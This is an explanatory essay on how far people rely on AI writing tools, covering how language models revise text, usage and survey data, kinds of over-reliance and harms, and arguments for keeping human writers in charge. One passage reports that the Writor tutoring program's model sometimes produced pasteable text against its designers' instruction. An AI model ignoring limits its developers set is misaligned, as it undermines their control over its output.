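# Reliance on AI writing tools, and whether they should supplement human writers or replace them

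## What AI writing tools do and what counts as relying on them too much

AI writing tools are programs that correct, rewrite or compose text at a person's request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Others, such as the grammar checker Grammarly, work inside a browser or word processor and mark up text as the person types. Most current tools use a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text from an instruction, or prompt. People use these tools for emails, essays, reports and fiction, and many users say they find it harder to write without them.

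People disagree about how much to rely on AI writing tools. Many people think the tools should supplement the human writer, who supplies the purpose, the main ideas and the final judgement. Others think it is acceptable for AI to replace some or all of the writing a person would otherwise have done, and others still think people should write without AI. Much of the argument depends on what "over-reliance" means, and people use the word for quite different complaints.

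### How a language model writes and revises

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a mathematical function. The input is a string of words, and the output is a probability for every word that could come next. After "I am writing to complain about the broken", a model might give "boiler" a probability of 30%, "window" 20% and "sonnet" almost nothing. The program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the string and runs the calculation again on the longer string. A 300-word letter takes about 400 steps, because the model actually works in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Many newer models generate working notes in the same way before they generate the reply that the user sees.

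The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next word better. At that point the model can only continue text, so it sometimes follows a question with another question. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again so that the model continues a request with a good answer. They may use examples of requests with ideal replies, or a second model that grades replies, adjusting the weights to make highly graded replies more likely. This second stage enables the model to follow an instruction like "make this shorter".

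Grammarly is mainly for correcting and improving existing text, while ChatGPT can also create it. *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?* (2025) argues that ChatGPT probably uses the same method for both jobs. When a writer pastes in a draft with an instruction, the model generates the whole document again, repeating most of the old words because they are now the most likely continuation. Any sentence can therefore change, including ones the writer was happy with. *Beyond the Chat* (2023), a study of text editing with chatbots, describes how the writer then has to compare the two versions and copy the good changes into the draft. Many products now highlight the changes, but someone still has to decide whether each one is an improvement.

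### From spelling to whole texts

Suppose a tenant is writing to a landlord about a boiler that has been broken for three weeks. The tenant relies on an AI tool least when it only corrects the spelling. The tool can also edit the letter, cutting long sentences or making the tone firmer, or assess whether it is persuasive and what is missing. Asking for ideas goes further because some of the content then comes from the tool, such as a suggestion to claim back part of the rent. The tenant relies on the tool more if it writes the paragraph about the rent, and most if the tenant types "complain about boiler, want money back" and sends whatever it produces. This order is rough, since one borrowed idea can matter more to a letter than ten rewritten sentences.

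OpenAI's own logs are the best starting point for measuring how commonly people use AI for writing. Chatterji and colleagues had an automated classifier sort about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans, one per conversation, without any person reading them. By mid-2025, writing made up 24% of all messages and about 40% of messages related to paid work. Its share of all messages had fallen from 36% a year earlier because other uses grew faster. The number of writing requests still rose around fourfold, as daily messages grew from about 450 million to 2.6 billion over roughly the same year.

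Over the whole sampling period, the most common type of writing request to ChatGPT was to edit or criticise text that the user supplied (10.6% of all messages). Personal writing and communication came next at 8%, then translation at 4.5%, then arguments and summaries, with fiction last at 1.4%. Together, the types that start from existing text make up about two thirds of all writing requests.

It would be easy to read this as two thirds supplement and one third replacement, and I think that reading is wrong.

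The two thirds include translations and summaries, in which the model writes every word, and "edit" covers both moving a comma and rewriting a page. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classes a request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual, as automation, meaning that the person hands over the task with little input. OpenAI's scheme classes the same exchange as a modification of the user's text. Across all tasks, not just writing, Anthropic classed 45% of conversations with its chatbot as automated in November 2025 and 52% as collaborative.

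OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still listed writing among the three leading uses of ChatGPT in August 2026, along with practical guidance and information-seeking. People were also more than twice as likely to ask for a finished task or product at work as elsewhere. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, writing came up more often in work messages than in others. Documents and reports were the main product of 15% of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and 20% of those for work, where email drafts made up another 7%. More than 80% of creative writing was personal, much of it fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry.

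How much of the writing people delegate to AI seems to depend partly on the product. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a programming agent that can carry out long tasks on its own, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. Claude Code sessions involved more delegation even when both products ran the same model. People who choose a programming agent may be more willing to delegate, though, which could explain some of the difference.

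Surveys of students come closest to covering the whole range of uses, from ideas to finished text. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work. For that work, 40% had asked for research ideas and 39% had used AI to structure their thoughts. A quarter had included AI-generated text after editing it, and 12% had included it directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. When asked about use for any purpose, not just assessed work, 37% said they used AI to enhance or edit their writing. Students have reasons to understate the heavier uses, so the 12% figure is more likely too low than too high.

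*An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) logged what 77 students asked for. Of these, 34 wanted a review, most often proofreading, and only 7 asked for a paragraph written from an idea. Those who wanted feedback rarely specified what to judge, and a couple just asked for a grade. Use is less common among the general public. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), 21% of people used AI weekly to create media of any kind, including images and code.

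### Reliance, and why the usual test fails

Reliance is the behaviour of using a tool's output in one's own work. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. For example, an office worker short of time may send an email a chatbot wrote despite distrusting it. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, trace this distinction to research on decision aids, which are machines that recommend an answer that later turns out right or wrong.

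Over-reliance has a clear definition when a machine's advice is either right or wrong. If a program advises a doctor on 100 scans and gets 20 of them wrong, over-reliance is following any of the wrong advice, and under-reliance is overruling any of the right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the program when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case.

The definition requires a correct answer, and writing seldom has one. Whether the tenant's letter should end "I would be grateful for a reply" or "I expect a reply by Friday" depends on the landlord and on how confrontational the tenant wants to be. There is also often no single moment when the writer accepts the tool's output, because the text passes back and forth many times. And as Hossain and Nawmi stress, the harm that worries teachers lies mostly outside the text. A student can hand in a flawless essay and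 have learned nothing from it, yet this would count as perfect reliance under the doctor's test. The test still works for the parts of a text that can be plainly false, such as dates, quotations and references to laws.

Over-reliance in writing therefore needs a wider definition, as relying on a tool where this makes the text worse or deprives the writer of something they value, such as skill or control. Whether someone relies too much then depends on the person. A tenant who never wanted to be good at writing letters may lose nothing by having a tool write one, while a law student who has it write a practice brief loses the practice. The definition is hard to apply because people can't always tell what they are losing, so asking them won't settle whether they rely too much.

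Surveys can show how writers use AI tools. Hossain and Nawmi wrote 20 statements about AI use and had 382 undergraduates at one US university rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements cover four types of reliance, which differ in how much of the thinking writers do themselves and how much of the work they give to the tool. In the results, strategic reliance had two separate parts, planning and checking.

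| Type of reliance | A typical statement, paraphrased | Average score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic: deliberate use | I set clear objectives before each session with the tool | 3.54 |
| Strategic: critical evaluation | I check facts in AI text against authoritative sources | 5.11 |
| Instrumental | I use the tool to rephrase or clarify complex sentences | 3.92 |
| Dialogic | I use the tool as a partner for brainstorming | 4.29 |
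| Dependent | I accept the output by default, even where I could write the passage myself | 2.64 |

Only 17 of the 382 students scored highest on dependent reliance, but that may understate the problem. Hossain and Nawmi also interviewed 14 of the students, and the seven who described wholesale outsourcing all placed it in the past. They may have stopped, or they may have been reluctant to admit a current habit. Students' scores for checking facts also had almost no relation to their scores for dependence (a correlation of −0.09, where −1 would be perfect opposition), though one would expect careful checkers to reject a statement about rarely questioning the tool's accuracy. Students who hardly use AI probably disagree with both kinds of statement, which hides the opposition among those who do use it. All 14 interviewees mixed several types of reliance from task to task, so the types describe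 ways of working rather than kinds of students.

### Four different harms

The tenant's letter can go wrong in four ways, and "over-reliance" gets used for all of them.

An AI writing tool might cite a housing law that doesn't exist, and a tenant might send the text without checking it. This is overreliance in the older sense used for decision aids, where a person fails to catch the tool's error. Careful checking prevents it.

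Or the letter might be excellent, but after a year of handing every letter to the tool, the tenant can no longer write one alone. Researchers call this deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. They usually suspect that it happens through cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to an outside aid. Checking the letter for errors does little to address deskilling, and no reader could detect it from the letter.

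Lost individuality is harder to see in a single text. A letter requesting a boiler repair may get results just as fast if it resembles thousands of others. The loss becomes noticeable when someone compares many texts, as a teacher or magazine editor does, and it affects readers as well as the writer. When texts by different people grow more alike, this is called homogenisation.

Writers can also lose control of meaning when they edit with an AI tool. If a tenant writes "I will stop paying rent in May" and asks for a more professional tone, the tool might return "I may need to consider my options". The new sentence is grammatical and contains no factual error, but it drops the threat to stop paying. Even light editing can change the meaning this way because the model regenerates the whole text, and a tenant who skims the new version may not notice.

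The same way of using AI can cause one of these harms without causing another, so each harm needs its own evidence. A novelist who drafts alone and has a tool polish every page still practises plot and dialogue, but may lose a distinctive voice. A student who takes the outline from a chatbot and writes every sentence unaided may keep their voice but miss the practice in building an argument.

### How to measure a loss

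Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't is a poor way to find out how AI affects them. Weak writers may use it more often, in which case the users would write worse even if the tool had done them no harm. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people at random to write with or without AI. The groups are then alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the tool.

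An essay written with AI reflects both the person and the tool. To see what the person can do alone, researchers use an unassisted test, a task done without AI after a period of using it. Hossain and Nawmi summarise a randomised experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) that shows why one measure isn't enough. Writers with AI improved their essay scores more than the comparison groups, but had no advantage in what they learned or in applying it elsewhere.

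Studies mark their tests on different scales, so researchers often convert results to an effect size, written d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ spread of individual scores

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. In a hypothetical study, 50 people practise writing with AI for six weeks and 50 practise without it. Everyone then writes an essay alone. The AI group averages 66 marks and the other group 70, with a spread of 10 marks in each. Dividing the difference by the spread gives d = (66 − 70) ÷ 10 = −0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised without AI scores higher than about two thirds of those who practised with it. If the spread were 20 marks, the same four-mark gap would give a d of −0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whether d is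 positive or negative.

With 50 people in each group, chance could easily shift the result by 0.2 in either direction, and the data would fit a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to about −0.8. A d also doesn't show what caused a difference. In the student survey, those who scored highest on instrumental reliance differed from those who scored highest on dialogic reliance by 0.45 on originality and 0.41 on critical thinking. But the students had chosen their own ways of working, and the scores reflect how far they said they used AI to be original or to think critically, because nobody tested either skill.

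## What writers, workers and students say about their dependence

Most of the evidence that people depend on AI to write comes from surveys about their own habits and feelings, and some of these surveys are weak. In August 2025, a company that offers CV templates polled 1,000 full-time US workers who used a chatbot every week, and 49% said that writing professional documents was harder without AI. That figure doesn't apply to workers in general, and the company has a commercial interest in people's worries about their writing.

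"Harder" is ambiguous too, and the poll results don't show which meaning workers had in mind. Workers may find writing without AI harder than writing with it, even if they write as well as ever, which means only that the tool is useful. Or they may find it harder than it was before they started using AI, in which case they are reporting a loss of skill.

### Public worry about dependence

For *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues worked with the polling company Gallup to survey a nationally representative sample of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 in October 2025. Of these, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes people less smart and 62% that it makes people learn less. The answer scale had no neutral option, and the figures include people who agreed only slightly. 45% of respondents had used AI for writing in the previous month.

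These are opinions about people in general, and people often think a danger applies more to others than to themselves. TEXT (2026), a research centre at Aarhus University, found that Danish communication professionals were moderately worried about AI replacing people in their field but didn't seem as worried about their own jobs. So the share of young Americans who feel lazier themselves could be well below 79%.

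Many people who worry about dependence on AI still use it. In a UK survey by the research company Verian, 71% were concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Among the 38% who were very concerned, two thirds used AI at least occasionally and one in five used it every day.

Use for writing is also growing. In August 2025, 60% of US adults told the pollster YouGov that they never used AI to help them write, and 12% said they used it at least weekly. About a year later, according to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, those shares were 51% and 17%. In the 2025 poll, use varied a lot with age but little with how well people thought they wrote. That is some evidence against the idea that AI mainly attracts weak writers, although people may misjudge their own writing.

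### Why students worry more than professionals

In a publicly funded survey in November and December 2025, TEXT questioned 155 communication professionals and 364 Danish upper secondary students. About half of each group used AI daily. Of the professionals, 82% said AI made them more productive and none said it made them less productive. The figures for students were 54% and 30%. One student wrote, "I feel a little dumber every time I use it."

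TEXT attributes the difference to the groups' different goals. An employer judges a speechwriter on the speech, while a student writes an essay mainly to learn. The professionals were also 50 years old on average and had learned to write long before chatbots existed, while the students were still learning.

This explanation is plausible, but the two groups differ in other ways. Among the professionals, 71% had received some training in AI, compared with a third of the students. The professionals came through a rhetoric consulting firm, and some of the students came from an academy for high achievers, so neither group is typical. People who write for a living may also be reluctant to report that they are getting worse at it.

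In the survey, students who trusted AI output and edited it little tended to say that AI made them less productive, whereas professionals reported gains whatever their habits. Accepting text too easily might have made these students less productive, or students who were already struggling might have had less time or energy to edit.

HEPI (2026), the think tank that published Stephenson and Armstrong's student survey, reports that many UK undergraduates say AI saves time and frees them for deeper analysis, while others worry that it undermines independent thinking and academic skills. Students can hold both views. In a YouGov survey for Studiosity (2026), a company that sells study support, 95% of students felt they were learning with AI and 43% worried that it was eroding their critical thinking, so at least 38% must have believed both.

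The students could be right about both. A student might learn more history from a chatbot's explanations while getting less practice at building an argument. But the students might also be wrong about either, because they are judging changes in themselves that they can't easily check.

### How well people can judge themselves

Frequent use of AI can make people more confident without making them better informed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 US adults whether they understood the basics of how AI works, then had them judge whether 12 statements about it were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all respondents. Yet daily users judged only 49% of the statements correctly, and the whole sample 48%, about what they would get by guessing. Knowing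 how AI works is different from writing well, but people's confidence in their writing could similarly grow without their writing improving.

People can also fail to notice that their writing has improved. In one of the writing experiments that Lira and colleagues ran alongside their survey, people practised cover letters either with AI or alone, then wrote one without help. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters but rated their own skill about the same as the others did. Students may therefore be wrong when they feel that a chatbot has made them "dumber", or that it has done them no harm.

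Self-reports are more reliable about feelings than about use or skill. Students are the best source on whether they feel guilty about using AI, and novelists on whether they still enjoy drafting. People can also say roughly what they use the tools for, though they may hide uses that could get them into trouble. They can only guess how well they would write without the tools until they take an unassisted test.

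### Professional writers who use AI and those who don't

The most detailed source on professional writers is Bernoff's *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025). In August and September 2025, Bernoff surveyed 1,190 writing professionals, including journalists, ghostwriters, marketers and editors, and analysed 291 fiction authors separately. Gotham Ghostwriters, a US ghostwriting agency, paid for the survey. The agency and several writers' organisations recruited respondents from their networks, so the results may not hold for writers in general.

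Of the writing professionals, 61% used AI at least sometimes and 26% used it daily. The users mostly described a supporting role for it, with 72% asking for titles or headings and 68% using it to brainstorm. Of these users, 63% had it generate text that they then edited, and only 7% published its text without significant editing. In larger companies and agencies, two thirds of those using AI had decided to do so themselves, and 14% had managers who required it.

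In Bernoff's survey, 8% of content marketers who used AI had published its text without significant editing. A year later, Allsopp (2026), in *69% of Marketers Are Publishing More AI Content Than Last Year*, surveyed 301 people for Ahrefs, which sells marketing software. *Ahrefs finds 7% of AI-using marketers publish mostly unedited AI content* (Rijo, 2026) adds that only 3% trusted AI text without a human review. The two surveys reached different people and worded the question differently, so the similarity between 8% and 7% could be a coincidence. Still, the surveys give no sign that marketers stopped editing as they published more.

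The biggest divide in Bernoff's results is between users and non-users. He sorted the writing professionals into four groups. Advanced users worked with AI daily and used it for at least six kinds of task a week, basic users for three to five, and dabblers for fewer. Non-users used it rarely or never.

| Group | Share of writers | Median income | Think AI is good for the profession | Have considered giving up writing or editing because of AI | Freelancers who say AI cut their income |
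|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 15% | $120,100 | 57% | 22% | 31% |
| Basic | 17% | $100,000 | 45% | 27% | 36% |
| Dabblers | 29% | $101,200 | 25% | 26% | 42% |
| Non-users | 39% | $73,400 | 3% | 24% | 44% |

Bernoff concludes that writers who use AI lightly would benefit from using it more, but the income figures only weakly support this. Two thirds of the copy editors and more than half of the journalists were non-users, compared with about a quarter of the content marketers, so some of the income gap may reflect differences in pay between professions. Income also doesn't rise steadily with use, since dabblers earned slightly more than basic users.

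A single survey also can't show how much of the gap in attitudes comes from using AI and how much comes from the reasons people had for using or avoiding it. Trying AI may well win some writers over, but those who thought it was theft or hated its prose probably never became heavy users. More experience wouldn't settle an objection about copyright, and 93% of non-users thought it unfair that companies train AI on their work without permission.

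About a quarter of both users and non-users had considered leaving the profession because of AI, though the two groups disagreed about almost everything else. Even among advanced users, 51% expected fewer opportunities for writers within five years, while 36% expected more.

Most users (74%) also said AI made them more productive, and the average gain reported across all users was 31%. On quality, 43% said their writing had improved, 49% saw no difference and 9% said it was worse. Bernoff did not test these claims, and his results don't cover how well users could still write without AI, so a writer may have become both faster and more dependent.

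These figures can't yet be compared with a second year's. Bernoff (2026) launched a new edition of the survey in August 2026 and, in *World’s largest AI/writing survey; publishing notes from Shanghai; AI brand backlash*, called the earlier analysis "certainly now obsolete" because the tools had improved so much. The new questionnaire repeats many of the old questions, and the target was 2,000 replies. The results are due in early 2027, according to Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession*.

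### AI as a rival or a collaborator

Researchers at New York University asked more directly about keeping up one's skills. Their survey, described in NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026) and funded by the US National Science Foundation, covered 403 professional writers in marketing, publishing, education and the arts. It measured how much each writer saw AI as a collaborator and how much as a rival. A writer who sees AI as a rival tries to outdo it where it is weak, for example by writing about a community it has little information about.

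Writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and more job satisfaction, but put less effort into maintaining their own skills. Those who saw it as a rival did more to maintain their skills and their relationships with other writers, with no clear difference in productivity or satisfaction. They also had more experience with AI than writers who held neither attitude strongly.

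Writers who scored high on both attitudes did the most to maintain their skills, and they were about as productive as writers who saw AI only as a collaborator. This gives some support to the view that AI should supplement writers, since it suggests that people can use it heavily and still practise.

But it isn't strong evidence that the attitude itself protects anyone. Ambitious writers might learn a new tool thoroughly and also work on their craft, whatever they think of AI. The researchers also asked writers what they did to maintain their skills but didn't measure those skills. A survey of this kind can't show whether skill "atrophies" when a workflow removes the need for human judgement, as one of the researchers, Rama Adithya Varanasi, warns.

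### Writers' reports of lost work

Among the 806 writers in Bernoff's survey who freelanced or worked in small agencies, 45% said AI had reduced demand for their work and 40% said it had reduced their income. Advanced AI users were more divided, with 35% reporting less demand and 21% reporting more.

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey of 258 published novelists in the UK, conducted between February and May 2025, in which 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income. Much of the loss came from other jobs that support their novel-writing, such as copywriting and translation.

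A report by the Society of Authors and other UK arts organisations has a far higher figure. According to Publishers Weekly, 86% of the authors surveyed said AI had reduced their earnings, and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable. The organisations were campaigning for regulation of AI, and authors who had lost work had more reason to respond. According to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, the report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators across the arts, but a large sample can have the same imbalance.

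Second-hand reports can also make losses look more common than they are. In Bernoff's survey, 43% of writing professionals knew someone who had lost a job to AI, but only 10% of those in larger companies and agencies said their own organisation had laid off writers because of it. Both figures can be right, since many writers may know the same person. Writers also can't always tell why they are getting less work. A client who stops hiring them may have switched to a chatbot, cut the budget or found someone cheaper, and economists need data on jobs and pay to separate these causes.

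### Where people draw the line

The surveys rarely make people choose between AI that assists writers and AI that replaces them. The Cambridge survey came closest by asking novelists how they felt about AI doing particular tasks. Of the novelists, 97% were extremely negative about AI writing a whole novel and 87% about it writing short sections, compared with 43% for editing and 30% for finding facts.

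So novelists object more as AI does more of the writing, as one would expect if they want it to play a supporting role at most. But 43% were extremely negative about using it for editing, which suggests that not all novelists accept AI even as a supplement. Many regard editing as creative work and want no AI in it. Their expectations also differ from their wishes, since 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely.

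Many people would not consider using AI even for small writing tasks. In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 24% of US adults had used AI to draft or proofread something, while 39% had not and would not consider it. For writing an email to someone, 52% would not consider it. An email takes much less work than many drafts, so people may object more to AI replacing personal contact than to how much of the work it does. In a separate YouGov poll, 72% of Britons said they would be less likely to read an article that was partly AI-generated, and 3% said they would be more likely.

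Bernoff's questions about labelling suggest that advanced users distinguish more sharply than non-users between content that AI generates and content that a person writes with its help. Among advanced users, 55% wanted a label on all AI-generated content, but only 25% wanted one on content written with AI's help. Among non-users, the figures were 97% and 91%.

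## The case for AI as a supplement to the human writer

Writers' organisations, writing teachers, and some economists and designers of writing tools want AI to help people write without taking over, and they describe this in very similar words. The Authors Guild's (a US writers' association) *AI Best Practices for Authors* advises using AI to "support, not replace" the creative process. *AWAC Statement on AI and Writing Across the Curriculum* (Fodrey, Girdharry and colleagues, 2025) recommends that university students treat it as "a supplement rather than a replacement for critical thinking". The board of the Association for Writing Across the Curriculum, whose members help teachers of every subject use writing in their courses, unanimously endorsed the statement.

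The shared wording covers at least five reasons for keeping a person working on the text. Someone can accept one reason and reject another, and they don't all call for the same amount of human writing.

### Composing as a way of thinking

Many teachers believe that people work out what they think by writing it down. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, traces this idea partly to a 1981 paper in which Linda Flower and John Hayes set out a cognitive process theory of writing. Flower and Hayes asked people to think aloud as they wrote, then studied the recordings. They described three processes: planning, which includes setting goals and finding ideas; translating, or turning ideas into sentences; and reviewing, or judging and changing what is there. They found that any of these processes can interrupt any other, although textbooks often present them as stages. For example, people plan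 mid-sentence and revise sentences they haven't yet written down.

Suppose a man is writing a personal essay about clearing out his late father's garage. He plans a tribute to a careful, practical person. While describing a shelf of jars full of small metal parts, he writes "I had no idea what most of them were for" and realises that the essay is really about how little he knew his father, so he drops the tribute and plans again. In Flower and Hayes's terms, he translated his ideas into a sentence, found a problem when he reviewed it, and changed his main goal. If he had asked a language model to write the paragraph about the jars, he would probably have got the tribute he asked for and had no reason to question it.

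Writers are mostly unaware of how they form sentences, so the recordings revealed a lot about planning and reviewing but little about translating, the part a language model does most easily. This gap in the theory is awkward for the argument, because a person who likes AI drafts could say that the thinking happens in the planning and that a model may as well do the phrasing. One reply, based on the garage essay, is that if plans change in mid-sentence, a writer who hands over the sentences loses some of the chances to change the plan. But it is hard to say how many, and the recordings can't show it.

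Hayes later revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, removing planning and reviewing as separate processes and adding motivation and transcription (getting words onto the page). These changes do little to weaken the supplement view, which depends only on the more general claim that writing can change the writer's ideas.

That claim is also truer of some kinds of writing than others. In 1987, Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter distinguished "knowledge-telling", in which people put down what they already know, from "knowledge-transforming", in which they rework it to meet a goal. They saw knowledge-telling mainly in children, but adults do it too when they send an email to confirm a meeting, and they lose very little thinking if they have a chatbot write that email.

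*Writing is thinking*, a June 2025 editorial in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, argued that researchers find their main message by sorting years of data and analysis into a story. It asked whether readers of a paper written entirely by a model are getting the researchers' thoughts or the model's. It accepted the use of AI to improve grammar, search the literature or get past writer's block. The editorial also cited research linking handwriting to wider brain connectivity and better learning, but this is weak evidence against having AI write papers, because a scientist who types every word without AI misses out on those benefits too.

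### Four more reasons to keep people writing

People learn to write by practising, and a tool that writes for them takes away that practice. University writing centres, where students discuss their drafts with a tutor, came to this view long before chatbots. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher et al., 2026) describes the US centres of the 1940s as "fix-up shops" that cleaned up papers before students submitted them. By the 1980s, tutors were trying to improve the writer instead of the paper, and they had stopped supplying ready-made sentences because students learned little from them. Liu and colleagues think current AI tools repeat the fix-up shops' mistake. They also cite studies in which writing centres improved students' writing and confidence, but those students worked with human tutors, so the benefits may not carry over to a program that copies the tutors' methods.

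The argument from variety concerns readers and other writers. An applicant who has a chatbot polish a cover letter may gain without much loss to anyone else, but if every applicant does it, employers get letters they can hardly tell apart. Each person has a reason to use the tool and no reason to consider the small loss to everyone else. The Authors Guild warns of a culture of "homogenized mashups of what has come before". It had a financial interest in the warning, because it was arguing for writers' right to license their books to AI companies, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

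Someone must also answer for what a text says, and a language model can't apologise, lose its job or explain what it meant. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* describes how the publisher Hachette cancelled the US release of a novel by Mia Ballard after online allegations that generative AI had written it. As the author, Ballard had to explain the text, whether or not the allegations were true. She denied using AI to write the book and said that someone she had hired to edit it had used it.

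The argument that a person must answer for a text requires less human writing than it seems to. A minister answers for a speech that an aide wrote, and people who hire ghostwriters put their own names on books they didn't write. Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting* (2026), written by a group of ghostwriters and editors, holds writers and clients jointly responsible for a text's accuracy and quality, however they produced it. To answer for a text, a person has to understand it, check it and approve it. Writing it may help with all three, but isn't strictly necessary.

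Finally, the act of writing can matter to the writer, apart from the finished text. The man with the garage essay may want to find the words for his father himself, even if a chatbot could find better ones and no reader would ever know. Similarly, a walker may want to hike to a summit even if a cable car goes there. Fodrey and colleagues make a related point when they describe writing as a way of taking part in academic and public life.

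### What evidence can settle

Experiments can test whether writing gives people ideas they would otherwise miss, whether AI use makes people worse at writing without it, and whether it makes texts more alike, but they can't settle how much these effects matter. Losing skill, for instance, matters little to a tenant who never wanted to be good at writing letters.

The claim that someone must answer for a text is a moral judgement. Evidence still matters in applying it, because a person who signs off AI text without reading it properly is answerable only in name. Experiments are even less able to settle what writing is worth to the writer. Researchers can ask whether people enjoy drafting, but no result could show that someone is wrong to care about having written their own essay.

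The stricter forms of the supplement view, which ask people to write the first draft themselves, rest heavily on claims that evidence could overturn. If people who used AI drafts thought just as well, stayed just as skilled and produced writing just as varied, a human check on every text would still be justified because someone must answer for it, but requiring a human first draft would not be. People who value writing for its own sake could still write their own drafts, but they would have little reason to expect others to do the same.

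### The economic argument for augmentation

Some economists prefer AI that assists workers because they worry about who will hold power. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what workers already do, from augmentation, in which it enables them to do new things. Both raise output per hour of work. But workers whom a business needs can demand a share of the gains and a voice in decisions, and they lose that bargaining power if a machine can replace them. A society could tax the owners of the machines and share out the proceeds, but people who had lost their economic power would have little political power to insist on it. Brynjolfsson named this trap after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human, which he thinks encouraged researchers to imitate people when they could have built tools that do what people can't.

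He also thinks augmentation creates more wealth. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of free time and clay pots but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and he cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

Businesses may still choose automation too often. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work, and easier to cut labour costs than to find new customers. The US tax system also encourages automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson proposes removing incentives like these without slowing the technology down.

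Brynjolfsson was writing before ChatGPT and about the whole economy, and his categories fit writing only loosely. An editor who uses AI to check copy twice as fast is using it as a supplement, but the publisher may then need half as many editors. A small exporter might have AI write all its product descriptions in a language that nobody at the firm speaks. Although the AI does all the writing, this is augmentation in his sense, because the firm can now do something it couldn't do before.

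Whether assistance protects jobs depends partly on demand. Brynjolfsson gives the example of the jet engine, which let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour. Demand for flights rose so much that airlines employed more pilots. Demand for writing might not rise like that, particularly if readers' time limits it.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment someone else's work. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt those drivers but enabled many other people to earn money by driving. Language models may similarly take away the advantage of people who sell fluent writing, while helping an engineer with good ideas and poor English to write well.

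This is a serious problem for using the economic argument to defend writers in particular. Workers in general might even gain bargaining power while professional writers lose theirs. Brynjolfsson accepts part of the point, since he says most technologies both augment and automate, depending on how people use them.

### Three versions of the view

The arguments so far explain why people should keep writing, but the supplement view also needs a reason for AI to help. For the ghostwriters, the reason is that writing takes a lot of work, and a tool can save some of it. In Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution*, professors share many of the worries of colleagues who refuse AI, but think resistance alone can't prepare students for jobs where AI is already in use. Human help is also scarce, and one expert who tried Liu and colleagues' tool compared it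 to "a writing center at 3 AM".

Supporters disagree about how much help is acceptable. The strictest would let AI criticise a text but not write any of it. Others would let it edit a first draft written by a person, and the most permissive would let it write the draft for a person to revise.

#### AI as a critic

The strict version takes writing centres as its model. Tutors there ask what the student wants to achieve, say how the text strikes them as readers and give reasons for their comments. They try not to supply wording. One of the ten tutors whom Liu and colleagues interviewed never gives a student more than four words in a row, because students tend to want to use any complete sentence they are given. Two others ask students to close their laptops and talk.

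Liu and colleagues built these habits into a program called Writor. The writer first describes the task and the likely readers, then chooses goals for the revision. Writor highlights passages of the draft and adds praise or criticism beside them, often ending with a question. When a writer asks for an example, Writor looks for one elsewhere in the draft and, if it finds none, makes one up on a different topic. The designers told the underlying model not to produce text that a student could paste in, but it occasionally did so in longer conversations. Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers reviewed Writor, but no one has yet shown that students learn more with it.

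For the garage essay, a comment might read, "As a reader, I wonder why the jars get more space than your father." The man would then have to work out why, and might reach the idea he could have missed on his own. He would still write every word and get all the practice.

But criticism can also steer people. One expert said that such specific comments on highlighted text would create pressure to make the changes. If thousands of people get the comment that their essay needs a clearer lesson at the end, their essays could become more alike, even though each person wrote every sentence of their own essay.

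#### AI after a human draft

In the second version, the man writes the whole essay and then asks a chatbot to tighten it. By then he has probably discovered what the essay is about. He also has a record of what he meant, so he can check the changes against it. If the chatbot replaces "I had no idea what most of them were for" with "Each jar held a piece of his story", he can see that the new sentence reverses his point.

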